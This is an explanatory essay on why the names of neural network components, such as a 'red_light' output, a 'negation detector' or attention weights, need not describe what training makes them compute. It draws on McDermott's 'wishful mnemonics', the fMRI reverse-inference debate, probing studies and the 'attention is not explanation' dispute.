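# When a neural network component's name tells us what it computes

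## What a component's name claims and why training may not honour it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a driving decision, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the layout of those steps, but an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the weights, the numbers that govern each step. Designers usually divide the layout into parts and name them after jobs, such as attention, expert, planner, memory, value function or concept. Here, a *component* is any part that the designers mark off and name, whether it is a module, a layer, a stored vector of numbers or a single output. Its *label* is that name, taken as a description of what the component does.

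People infer what a component does from its name, but training may not make the name accurate. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two stages. A neural network takes a dashcam image and sets a few yes-or-no outputs, including `pedestrian` and `red_light`. A fixed logical rule then stops the car if either of those two is on. Training scored only the decision to stop or go, and the rule treats the two outputs alike, so the network can get every decision right even if `red_light` also comes on for pedestrians. Anyone who sees that `red_light` is on and concludes that the car stopped for a red light will then be wrong whenever someone has stepped into the road at a green light. The error becomes dangerous if the same network is used with a rule for ambulances, which may cross red lights in an emergency,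 because the ambulance then drives on when there are people in front of it.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest why this mistake is easy to make. In ordinary logic programming, the person who names a symbol also writes the rules that use it, assuming that its name and meaning match. Readers expect the same of trained systems, where nothing guarantees that they match.

### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott made this complaint about hand-written AI programs in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers liked to give their routines and data structures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what you would like the program to do rather than what it does. Paine adds that McDermott admitted to the habit himself. In a passage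 that Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott writes that a researcher who names his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that he misleads himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should call the loop G0034 and then see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recounts another case from the same paper. Some programs of the time represented knowledge as a web of linked words, with HAPPINESS joined to STATE-OF-MIND by an "is a" link. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with the arbitrary symbol G1073 leaves only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay then replaces every name at once, after which nobody could tell from the remaining structure whether the program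 was about happiness or hamburgers.

We can do the same with the car by renaming `red_light` to "unit 2" and asking what evidence there is that unit 2 detects red lights. The car's good record of stopping doesn't help answer this, because it would be equally good if unit 2 detected pedestrians as well as red lights.

Mitchell revived McDermott's phrase and applied it more widely, to the words "neural" and "learning", to an IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson program can "read" medical texts, and to the names of tests. High scores on a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation, for example, lead to headlines about machines that understand language. She argues that even if engineers know these terms are shorthand, the terms mislead the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing.

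*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of AI systems that keep records of their own processing, points out that humanlike labels may have precise technical definitions. This defence has some force for hand-written programs. If a programmer writes a routine called "Memory Retrieval", the name can be shorthand for a definition, and anyone who doubts it can read the code. A trained component has no code that spells out what it computes. The designer decides where it sits and what it connects to, and training determines the rest.

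### How training sets a component

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. In gradient training, a computer works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

The loss usually scores only the network's final output, and is then called an *end-task loss*. *Multigrade Neural Network Approximation* (2026) formalises this as choosing the inner layers and the output stage together to minimise the distance between their combined function and the target function. The formula has no separate term for the inner layers. Training therefore adjusts a component's weights only according to their effect on the final output, and the component's label is not part of the calculation.

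### Three senses of "function"

To say what a component is *for* can mean three different things, which philosophers of biology and technology have spent decades pulling apart.

One is what the designer meant the component to do, its *intended role*. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) discusses the gnomon of a sundial, the upright piece that casts the shadow. Cummins accepts that the gnomon is there because it casts a shadow that shows the time, but only because somebody put it there for that reason. Its presence depends on the designer's belief that it will do the job, and that belief can be wrong. A device intended to prevent accidents may be unable to prevent any. Cummins lists "complex computers" among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to differ.

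Another sense of "function" is historical. Larry Wright argued in his 1973 article *Functions* that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed a related idea, the "proper function", in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it kept earlier animals alive to reproduce and the noise did not. Similarly, a trained component's weights have their present values because earlier changes in that direction lowered the loss. The parallel is loose, since gradient training adjusts a single network rather than breeding a population, but it is close enough to say that training selected for whatever lowered the loss.

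Cummins's own account, which he thinks fits how scientists use the word "function", defines a part's function by its contribution to what the system can do, without reference to design or history. For example, we explain how an assembly line can produce a car by listing what each station can do and how the stations fit together, and a worker's function is whatever they do that figures in that explanation. More exactly, a part *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to ψ, when *x* can φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to φ. In a network, this is the component's *causal role*, meaning what it contributes to the trained network's behaviour. Function is relative to an analysis, so a worker can have one function when the line makes one product and another when it makes the next. Likewise,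 a component may do one thing on familiar inputs and something else on unfamiliar ones.

A trained component can have a function in all three senses, because it has a designer, a training history and present effects, but these functions can differ. The designers of the car meant `red_light` to detect red lights. Training selected for it being on whenever the car should stop, whatever the reason. In the ordinary car, it now helps the car stop for both lights and people. Moving it to the ambulance immediately changes its causal role, but not the designers' intention or the training history. The label records the designers' intention, so people can be misled if they use it as evidence about the causal role.

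### Probes, ablations and state swaps

Evidence about causal roles has to come from the trained network itself, and three techniques supply much of it.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some variable from a network's internal state. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) describes a well-known version that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find out whether an image network detects stripes, they feed the activity of one layer into a simple linear classifier and train it to respond when stripes are present. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about stripes, but the rest of the network may not use it.

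*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies it to networks that steer an agent through a simple environment. The researchers disabled one module at a time by altering its parameters, then counted the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. Disabling any one module strongly suppressed movement along a particular axis. A null result is harder to interpret, because another component may perform the same function. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses an artificial system of 24 components with roles fixed in advance, including three redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair has little effect, and the function is lost only when both are removed.

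In a *state swap*, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input or at another step. Suppose a component is meant to carry the number of apples in a picture. If the researcher copies its state from a run on a picture of eight apples into a run on a picture of two, the network should answer as if there were eight. This is more informative than simply damaging the component, because the researcher can predict which new answer should appear.

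### Why the same score allows different components

The difficulty with labels goes deeper than careless naming, and a little algebra shows why. Let a network have two parts, with *f* feeding *g*, so that its output is *y* = *g*(*f*(*x*)). The loss scores only *y*. Now take any invertible transformation *T*, that is, any recoding that some other operation *T*⁻¹ can exactly undo. Replace *f* with *T*∘*f*, which means "do *f*, then recode", and replace *g* with *g*∘*T*⁻¹, "decode, then do *g*". The new output is

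*g*(*T*⁻¹(*T*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

The two networks give the same output for every possible input. Any loss that depends only on outputs is therefore the same for both on any dataset, so adding more examples does not help to tell them apart.

Suppose a panel has ten lamps. Its designers want a "counter" to send the number of lit lamps, *n*, to a "reader", which should answer yes if *n* is seven or more. If a transformation *T* replaces *n* with 10 − *n*, the counter sends the number of *unlit* lamps instead, and the reader answers yes if it receives three or less.

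| Lamps lit | Intended counter sends | Reader: yes if 7 or more | Recoded counter sends | Reader: yes if 3 or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | no | 8 | no |
| 6 | 6 | no | 4 | no |
| 7 | 7 | yes | 3 | yes |
| 10 | 10 | yes | 0 | yes |

Any permutation of the eleven values from 0 to 10 would work as well as subtraction from ten, provided that whatever reads the values can undo it. There are 39,916,800 such permutations, including the one that leaves every value unchanged.

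Whether the recoding matters depends on what the label is supposed to support. A probe can recover *n* perfectly from the recoded counter, and moving the state from a panel with eight lit lamps to a panel with two changes the answer from no to yes, as it should. So the component does carry the count to the reader, but its output is not the count itself. Anyone who displays that output, or connects it to a machine that expects a plain number, will get 8 when two lamps are lit. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, allow this kind of recoding. By their definition, a network still has the "intended semantics" if each learned concept is an invertible recoding of one real concept, in any order, and the second part of the network undoes the recoding before applying the right rule.

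Their definition excludes a more damaging case, in which the counter sends 1 for seven or more lamps and 0 otherwise. The loss is unchanged because the reader needs only a yes or a no, but no operation can recover *n* from that signal. Bortolotti and colleagues study the same problem in a network that must report whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The network can do this perfectly by extracting only whether each digit is odd or even. With the digits restricted to a small range and the rule for combining them fixed in advance, they count 64 such shortcuts. When the network must also learn the rule, they count about 100,000.

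Trained networks do learn such shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall. A system given the correct rule from the start scored 0.99 on whether the sum was odd or even but 0.43 on the digits. One that learned its own rule also scored 0.99 on the answers but 0.07 on the digits. They show mathematically that reporting the sum itself leaves no room for shortcuts, and on that task the system with the correct rule scored 0.98 on answers and 0.99 on digits. The answer scores were nearly the same in all three cases, so they did not indicate how well the digit component matched its label.

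### What narrows the choice

The algebra assumes that the network can compute both the recoding and its reversal, but a network with limited capacity may not be able to. If the reader can only answer yes to values *above* some threshold, the counter cannot send 10 − *n*, because no threshold would then give the right answers. It could still send double the count, with a threshold of 13. Marconato and colleagues name two causes of such shortcuts, an over-flexible first stage and a rule that lets wrong concepts lead to right answers.

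Restricted wiring also helps. A network that adds two digits might have ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right. Marconato and colleagues warn that such a network may use the "left" outputs for the right digit, because addition gives the same total in either order. It cannot do so if the left outputs receive only the left image. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests a related idea on tasks that combine several wave-shaped functions. Networks with separately wired modules learned the correct function in each module, "up to scaling". Networks without that wiring did about as well on familiar data but much worse on unfamiliar data. The remaining scaling is a mild case of *T*, because a module may multiply its answer by a constant that later layers can divide out. Restricted wiring is not always enough, however.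 Bortolotti and colleagues processed each digit separately in all their experiments, including those with the poor digit scores.

The most direct remedy is to score the component itself, by adding a second term to the loss that compares the counter's output with the true number of lit lamps. This term penalises the recoded counter on every panel except those with exactly five lamps lit. However, someone has to supply the true values, which is often expensive, and the term constrains only the part that it scores. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks on digit pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested them on the missing pairs. Without extra supervision, the F1 score on those pairs was 0.01. Supervising the digits raised it to 0.40, and supervising both the digits and the rule raised it to 0.97. On familiar kinds of pair, all the networks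 scored at least 0.97.

Training on several tasks at once is a partial substitute. If a second reader has to output whether the number of lit lamps is even, a single yes or no from the counter is no longer enough. The counter can still send 10 − *n* instead of *n*, because each reader can separately learn to reverse the subtraction.

### Bypass, leakage and absorption

*Role drift* is any departure of a component from its intended role, whether it is there from the start of training or develops gradually. The recoded counter is a mild example if its role included sending a number that people can read. Three other forms do more harm to inferences from labels.

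In *bypass*, the network gets its answer by a route that does not use the component. Imagine a network that totals grocery orders, with a "multiplier" for price times quantity and a separate connection that carries the raw order straight to the output layer. If the training data contain only twenty different orders, the output layer can store twenty totals and give the multiplier no weight. The multiplier might still compute the right product, and a probe might find it, but ablating the multiplier would not change the network's output.

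*Leakage* means that a component carries information its label does not cover. Suppose a network predicts bus delays, and one component is supposed to pass on only whether it is raining, as a number between 0 and 1. After training, it outputs 0.91 for rain on a weekday and 0.97 for rain at a weekend, and the next stage uses the difference to tell weekdays from weekends. The output still indicates rain, but someone who sets it to 0.97 by hand to see how rain affects the predicted delays is also signalling to the next stage that it is a weekend.

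*Absorption* occurs when one component does another's job in addition to its own. Suppose a "translator" turns French into English, a "spelling corrector" then processes the result, and the loss scores only the final English. The translator may learn to produce perfectly spelled text, leaving the corrector only to copy it. The pair works well, but if an engineer swaps in a different translator, every misspelling comes through. Similarly, the car's `red_light` output does the job of `pedestrian` as well as its own, and the car still stops every time it should.

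## What activity shows: the critique of reverse inference in brain imaging

People who want to know what a trained component does often start by checking when it is active. If a component called "planner" is more active on hard problems, they might conclude that the network is planning. Neuroscientists have long drawn such conclusions about brains, and since 2006 they have debated in detail when those conclusions hold. Much of their evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which roughly measures activity at each point in the brain by tracking changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task.

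An fMRI experiment can directly support a statement such as "language tasks activate area Z". In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of arguments from brain activity to mental process, which neuroscientists call *reverse inference*. In these arguments, researchers observe that area Z was active during their task, note that Z was active in other studies when people used mental process X, and conclude that the people in their task were using X.

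One of Poldrack's examples is a study of an economic game in which players could punish others for cheating. Punishing cheats activated the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure that many researchers link to reward, and the team inferred that the punishment was rewarding. Another team compared brain activity in rats and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack adds that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses such reasoning to explain activity that nobody had predicted.

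As a deduction, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have used a sprinkler. The argument would be valid only if Z were active when people use X and at no other time. Reverse inference can still suggest hypotheses and provide some evidence for them, so Poldrack did not conclude that it is worthless. In a later blog post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) regretted that peer reviewers had begun to dismiss papers for the "reverse inference fallacy", a phrase he says he would never use in a review.

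### How much evidence activity provides

Poldrack's proposal was to calculate how far activity should change a belief, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(X | active) / P(not X | active) = [P(X) / P(not X)] × [P(active | X) / P(active | not X)]

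The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the *posterior* odds that process X is engaged, given that the area is active. The first bracket holds the *prior* odds, which are the odds before we observe the activity. The second holds the *Bayes factor*, which divides how often the area is active when X is engaged by how often it is active when X is not. This ratio measures the area's *selectivity* for X. If the area is active equally often in both cases, the Bayes factor is 1 and observing activity leaves the odds unchanged.

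Poldrack used real data to test the common inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is using language. He searched the BrainMap database for activity within a cube 20 mm wide in that part of the brain. The database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
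| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. So activity in one of the brain's best-known language areas was weak evidence of language.

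The prior of 0.5 was also rather high, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. Using 27% as the prior gives a posterior of 45%, which is just the share of language comparisons among those that activated the area (166 of 365). Even after seeing the activity, a researcher should therefore think it more likely that the task did not involve language. Poldrack points out that researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task does not directly manipulate the process in question, which is when the prior tends to be low.

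The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the area. It rose to 4.5 with a 4 mm cube around the same point and fell to 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so activity in "Broca's area" as a whole is probably not very selective. A large named module in a neural network could have a similar problem, since a few of its units may respond selectively to something while the module as a whole is active on almost everything.

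### A negation detector

Suppose that designers put a component called "negation detector" into a network that reads sentences. After training, it is active on 90% of the inputs whose meaning depends on a negation, such as "the film was not good", and on 45% of all other inputs. If one input in five depends on a negation, then when the component is active, the chance that the input depends on a negation is only one in three.

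Out of 1,000 inputs, 200 need negation and the detector is active on 180 of them. It is also active on 360 of the other 800. So only 180 of its 540 activations, or one in three, come from inputs that need negation. The formula gives the same answer, since a Bayes factor of 2 raises the prior from 0.2 to 0.33.

Raising the hit rate would hardly help. If the detector were active on every input that needs negation, the posterior would rise only to 0.36. Cutting the false alarm rate from 45% to 1% would help much more. The detector would then be active on 180 inputs that need negation and 8 that don't, so the posterior would be about 0.96. That figure also depends on the base rate, meaning how common negation is. In texts where one sentence in a thousand needs negation, about 92% of this improved detector's activations would be false alarms.

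The name should affect only the prior. If designers who call a component a "negation detector" usually succeed in building one, the name is some reason to expect negation before anyone looks at the activity. It doesn't show how often this particular component is active when there is nothing to negate. The self-driving car's `red_light` output had the same problem, and only a count of its false alarms for pedestrians would have shown how weak its activity was as evidence of a red light.

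Researchers who study networks can run a network on as many inputs as they like and count the false alarms directly, while neuroscientists have to estimate selectivity from whatever their colleagues chose to study and publish. But the labels researchers give those inputs can rest on an untested assumption, a problem that *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2015) describes in psychology. The paper reports more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contains the phrase "working memory task". The phrase assumes that the task isolates one mental process, and later research has put that assumption in serious doubt for at least one popular task of this kind. The label "inputs that need negation" is open to the same objection, because the designers have sorted the inputs but have not observed the network negating anything. Even a posterior of 0.96 is only evidence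 about the input sentence, and the detector might merely be responding to the word "not".

### Narrower questions

Several researchers have defended weaker inferences from brain activity. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposes using activity to choose between theories without assuming that we know the function of any area. (Other authors use "forward inference" to mean the probability of activity given a process.) Henson's example is recognising words from an earlier list. Some psychologists think that recognition depends only on the strength of the memory, while others think it involves two processes, recollecting the occasion and merely sensing that the word is familiar.

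Henson and his colleagues scanned people who reported either "remembering" a word or just "knowing" that they had seen it. An area towards the back of the brain was more active for "remember" answers, an area in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" answers, and both were more active than they were for "new" answers. A single process that was stronger in one case than in the other should not produce this pattern, so the result favours the theory that there are two processes. This assumes that one process does not use different areas in different conditions of the same experiment.

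The result also depends on which theories are being compared. A further experiment showed that the right frontal area was most active when people were unsure of their answer, whether they had called the word old or new. This suggested that the area was involved in checking doubtful answers, so a theory with a single memory strength and a checking step could explain both experiments. Henson's method would suit a network whose designers disagree about whether it treats two kinds of sentence differently. It would not tell them whether the component called "negation detector" is responsible. His assumption is also risky in networks with redundant parts, where the same operation may run in different places.

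The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed another, more modest inference in 2014. Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that he wanted to avoid the awkward choice of a prior by considering only how probable the activity is under each hypothesis. The ratio P(active | X) / P(active | Y) then measures how strongly activity favours process X over a particular rival Y. If the negation detector is active on 90% of negations and 30% of questions, its activity favours negation over a question by three to one. This conclusion is sound and useful if those are the only two possibilities. But it doesn't show whether either is probable, and the comparison leaves out any rival that nobody thought of. For example, if the component is active on 95% of sentences that express doubt, with words like "hardly" and "unlikely", its activity slightly favours doubt over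 negation.

Florian Hutzler kept the Bayesian calculation but restricted it to a single task. A brain area that is active in many kinds of mental activity may be quite selective among the few processes that occur during a task such as reading. Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way, because they mostly use it in tasks where they don't know what to expect. Hutzler's restriction is easier to follow with neural networks. A detector's false-alarm rates on film reviews support inferences about film reviews, and anyone who wants to use the detector on legal contracts can measure them again on contracts.

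### Decoding at scale

A more ambitious response was to collect enough data to estimate selectivity for many processes at once. In 2011 Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a program that automatically extracts active brain coordinates and frequently used terms, such as "pain" or "working memory", from published fMRI papers. For each point in the brain and each term, it calculates how often papers report activity there when they use the term and when they don't. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the term given the activity. By 2015 the database covered more than 10,000 studies.

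Such data can correct a misleading impression. Nearly every kind of task activates the front part of the insula, a fold of the brain's surface. But in work that Poldrack and Yarkoni describe, researchers used Neurosynth and found that activity there most strongly indicates higher-level processes, such as switching between tasks and holding back a response.

Other researchers train classifiers directly on brain scans, which is called *decoding*. In the work that Poldrack and Yarkoni review, one classifier identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with over 80% accuracy, after training only on other people's scans. Another chose among 26 possibilities with over 50% accuracy, where chance is about 4%. These classifiers succeed at reverse inference by using activity across the whole brain, and their error rates are measured, but they depend on a fixed list of options. *Decoding brain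 activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, a paper on more open-ended methods, warns that accurate decoding has usually come with "high context-specificity", and that there is little evidence that the classifiers work at new sites or with new experimental designs.

### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate "selective for pain"?

A 2015 dispute tested these ideas. Studies of pain, deliberate control, conflict between responses and "salience" (the quality of standing out) all report activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue on the inner surface of the brain. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to decide which of these processes the activity indicates. They checked eight points along the strip. They found a reliable association from activity to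 pain at seven points, an association with conflict as well at one, and no association with executive control or salience at any. Out of several hundred psychological terms, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the only one of these processes that activity there reliably indicates.

Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed at length. In his first reply, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by z-score. A z-score shows how confident we can be that an association exists, and it grows with the number of studies, so a heavily studied topic can rank first with only a modest association. Ranking the terms by probability gave a different order. At one point in the region, "experiencing" scored 86%, "pain" 82% and "empathic" 81%. At another, the leading terms were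 "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned". When Yarkoni directly compared studies of pain with studies of salience, fear or the control of bodily functions, activity in the region did not distinguish them, though he warned that these comparisons had little statistical power.

Even the 82% is much less impressive than it looks, because Neurosynth sets the prior for every term at 50% to make rare and common terms easier to compare. Yarkoni noted in a second reply, *Still not selective* (2015), that "pain" actually occurs in about 3.5% of the studies. Going from 50% to 82% takes a Bayes factor of about 4.6, and the same factor raises a prior of 3.5% only to about 14%. "Motor" occurs in about 18% of the studies, so it would still be more probable than "pain" even if activity at that point provided no evidence about movement.

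Wager, Atlas and colleagues got a similar result from a hand count in *Pain in the ACC?*, a reply published in 2016. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the seven "pain-selective" points, and pain was the topic of 12% of them. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, reports that the same count gave 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

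Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that "selective" can mean that only pain activates the region, or that pain activates it more reliably than the other processes they were considering. They said they had meant the second, weaker sense. This is close to the kind of comparison Machery defends, and it has the same limit, because it covers only the alternatives considered. Yarkoni's analogy was a survey in which people choose between green, fuchsia, orange and yellow, and the surveyor then announces that green is the only colour people like.

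The critics' figures also have a weakness, because the 12% depends partly on how many pain studies neuroscientists happen to have run. Yarkoni concedes that pain could be ten times as common in real life as in the database, and that nobody knows the right prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani think he is too pessimistic because he judges a reverse inference by its posterior probability, while Poldrack had judged the one about Broca's area by its Bayes factor, and the two measures can rank the same hypotheses differently. A Bayes factor of 4.6 is moderate evidence, so the region's activity is informative about pain. But someone deciding whether a particular person is in pain needs the posterior, and on these figures the answer would usually be no.

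The Bayes factor itself is also biased. Researchers can easily cause strong pain in a scanner, but the pictures they use to provoke disgust or fear are mostly mild. A region that plays the same role in pain and emotion could therefore look more selective for pain. Yarkoni thinks this has probably inflated the figures for pain to some degree. The same bias would make the negation detector look more selective for negation if its designers tested it on blatant negations but only faint expressions of doubt.

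Later experiments suggest that giving the whole region one label was a mistake. *Distinct Regions within Medial Prefrontal Cortex Process Pain and Cognition* reports an experiment that varied pain, conflict and prediction error (the gap between what people expect and what happens). Pain produced activity lower down, while conflict and prediction error produced overlapping activity higher up, which partly supports Lieberman and Eisenberger. But the effects of prediction error also extended into the dorsal anterior cingulate, depending on how a person's brain was folded. Silvestrini (2020) gave people a hard mental task followed by painful stimulation. A pattern of activity in the region that predicted performance on the task reappeared during the pain, and it predicted how much the brain's response to the pain would increase. Silvestrini interprets this as evidence of separate but partly overlapping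 networks for pain and control. Wager and colleagues estimate that the region has about 550 million neurons, and they see no reason to expect one or two words to describe them all.

### Information that is present but unused

Even if the negation detector were perfectly selective, active whenever negation was needed and at no other time, the rest of the network might not use its activity. Similarly, a mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its noise even though the noise doesn't make the engine run.

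Brain activity can be a by-product in the same way. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of frontal areas that are more active when people respond slowly. The extra activity need not be what causes the delay. The fMRI signal adds up over time, so any area that works for longer will appear more active, whatever the reason for the delay.

Decoding does not remove this problem, because the classifier is the researcher's tool and not part of the brain. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if a researcher can decode some information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that a classifier may pick up information that the brain does not use. The review *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* explains that decoding also tests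 a whole set of signals together, so it does not identify which ones make a significant contribution.

A probe is a decoder for an artificial network, so the same criticism applies. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They first trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT's internal state. They then erased the part of the state the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Finally, they measured how much worse BERT predicted words from the altered state. If probes revealed what BERT uses, erasing the properties easiest to read should have done the most harm, but they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions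 depended on it.

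## Activity read through a name: attention weights and expert routing

Attention mechanisms and expert routers seem to avoid the problem with probes, because the network itself computes and uses the values that researchers read from them. An attention mechanism gives every input word a weight, and the network multiplies by those weights while computing its answer. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router selects a few "experts" for each word, and only those experts run. Researchers can record the weights and selections exactly, but people have often inferred their meaning from the names, assuming that a network relies on the words it "attends" to and that an "expert" specializes in a subject.

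### What an attention weight measures

Suppose a network has to judge whether a film review is positive. It first turns the word at each position *t* into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers *h*ₜ. The attention mechanism gives each state a score *s*ₜ and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The network uses them to form a weighted sum of the states, Σₜ αₜ*h*ₜ, and a final layer turns that sum into a prediction. If the words "a dull film" get scores of 0, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

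People understandably read such weights as an explanation, because the final layer receives nothing from the review except the weighted sum, and two thirds of the weight belongs to "dull". Researchers began to print reviews as heatmaps, with the heavily weighted words in darker colours. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote in 2016 that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

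However, a hidden state can contain information about more than its own word. The networks in this dispute were mostly recurrent, so they read the text in order and passed information from word to word. The state for "film" may therefore already contain the fact that the film was dull. In the extreme case where "dull" and "film" have the same state *h*, moving weight between them does not change the output, because α₂*h* + α₃*h* = (α₂ + α₃)*h*. The final layer may also respond strongly to one state and hardly at all to another with the same attention weight.

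### Changing the weights and checking the prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the usual reading on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. The other was the gradient, which estimates how much a slight change to the word's input would change the prediction. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

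On sentences from film reviews, attention and gradients agreed only modestly, with a τ of about 0.35. On posts about hockey or baseball, τ was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ was about 0.6 for the sentences and at least 0.75 for the posts. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because recurrent networks mix words together before attention weighs them. Jain and Wallace don't treat the gradient or the deletion test as the true measure of importance, but those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

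They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the network gave most weight to "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights at random among the words typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals and found a set that emphasised "was" and gave the same output of 0.01. A heatmap of these weights would suggest that the network classified the review as negative because of "was".

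Such substitutes existed for many inputs in every dataset, and their weights often differed from the originals by nearly the greatest possible amount. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classed as showing diabetes. Changing the weights on those notes did change the prediction, as the name "attention" would lead a reader to expect. Jain and Wallace suggest that this happened because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

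### The uniform-weight control

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's search for substitute weights had too much freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the prediction is a single number, so many different weightings of the words can give the same result. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights for each review separately, without showing that a single attention mechanism could produce them all. They acknowledged that the trained mechanism might be unlikely to produce their substitutes.

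Wiegreffe and Pinter added a control that had been missing. They trained the same networks with every word's weight fixed at the same value, so that attention could not single out any word, and compared the F1 scores:

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
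| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention added less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks from their later tests, since we learn little about attention in general by altering weights that a task hardly needs. The control is limited because it tests only what the task requires. A network trained with learned weights may still depend on them even if another network can do the task without them.

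They also trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while weighting the words differently. This worked, though it is harder than searching review by review because one attention mechanism has to produce all the new weights. On film reviews, such a network scored 0.906, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a measure whose maximum is about 0.69. But the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without disturbing the predictions. Retraining the original design from a different random start also changed the weights, and it changed them a great deal on hospital notes of patients without diabetes. Someone using attention to explain those predictions could get a different explanation from each training run.

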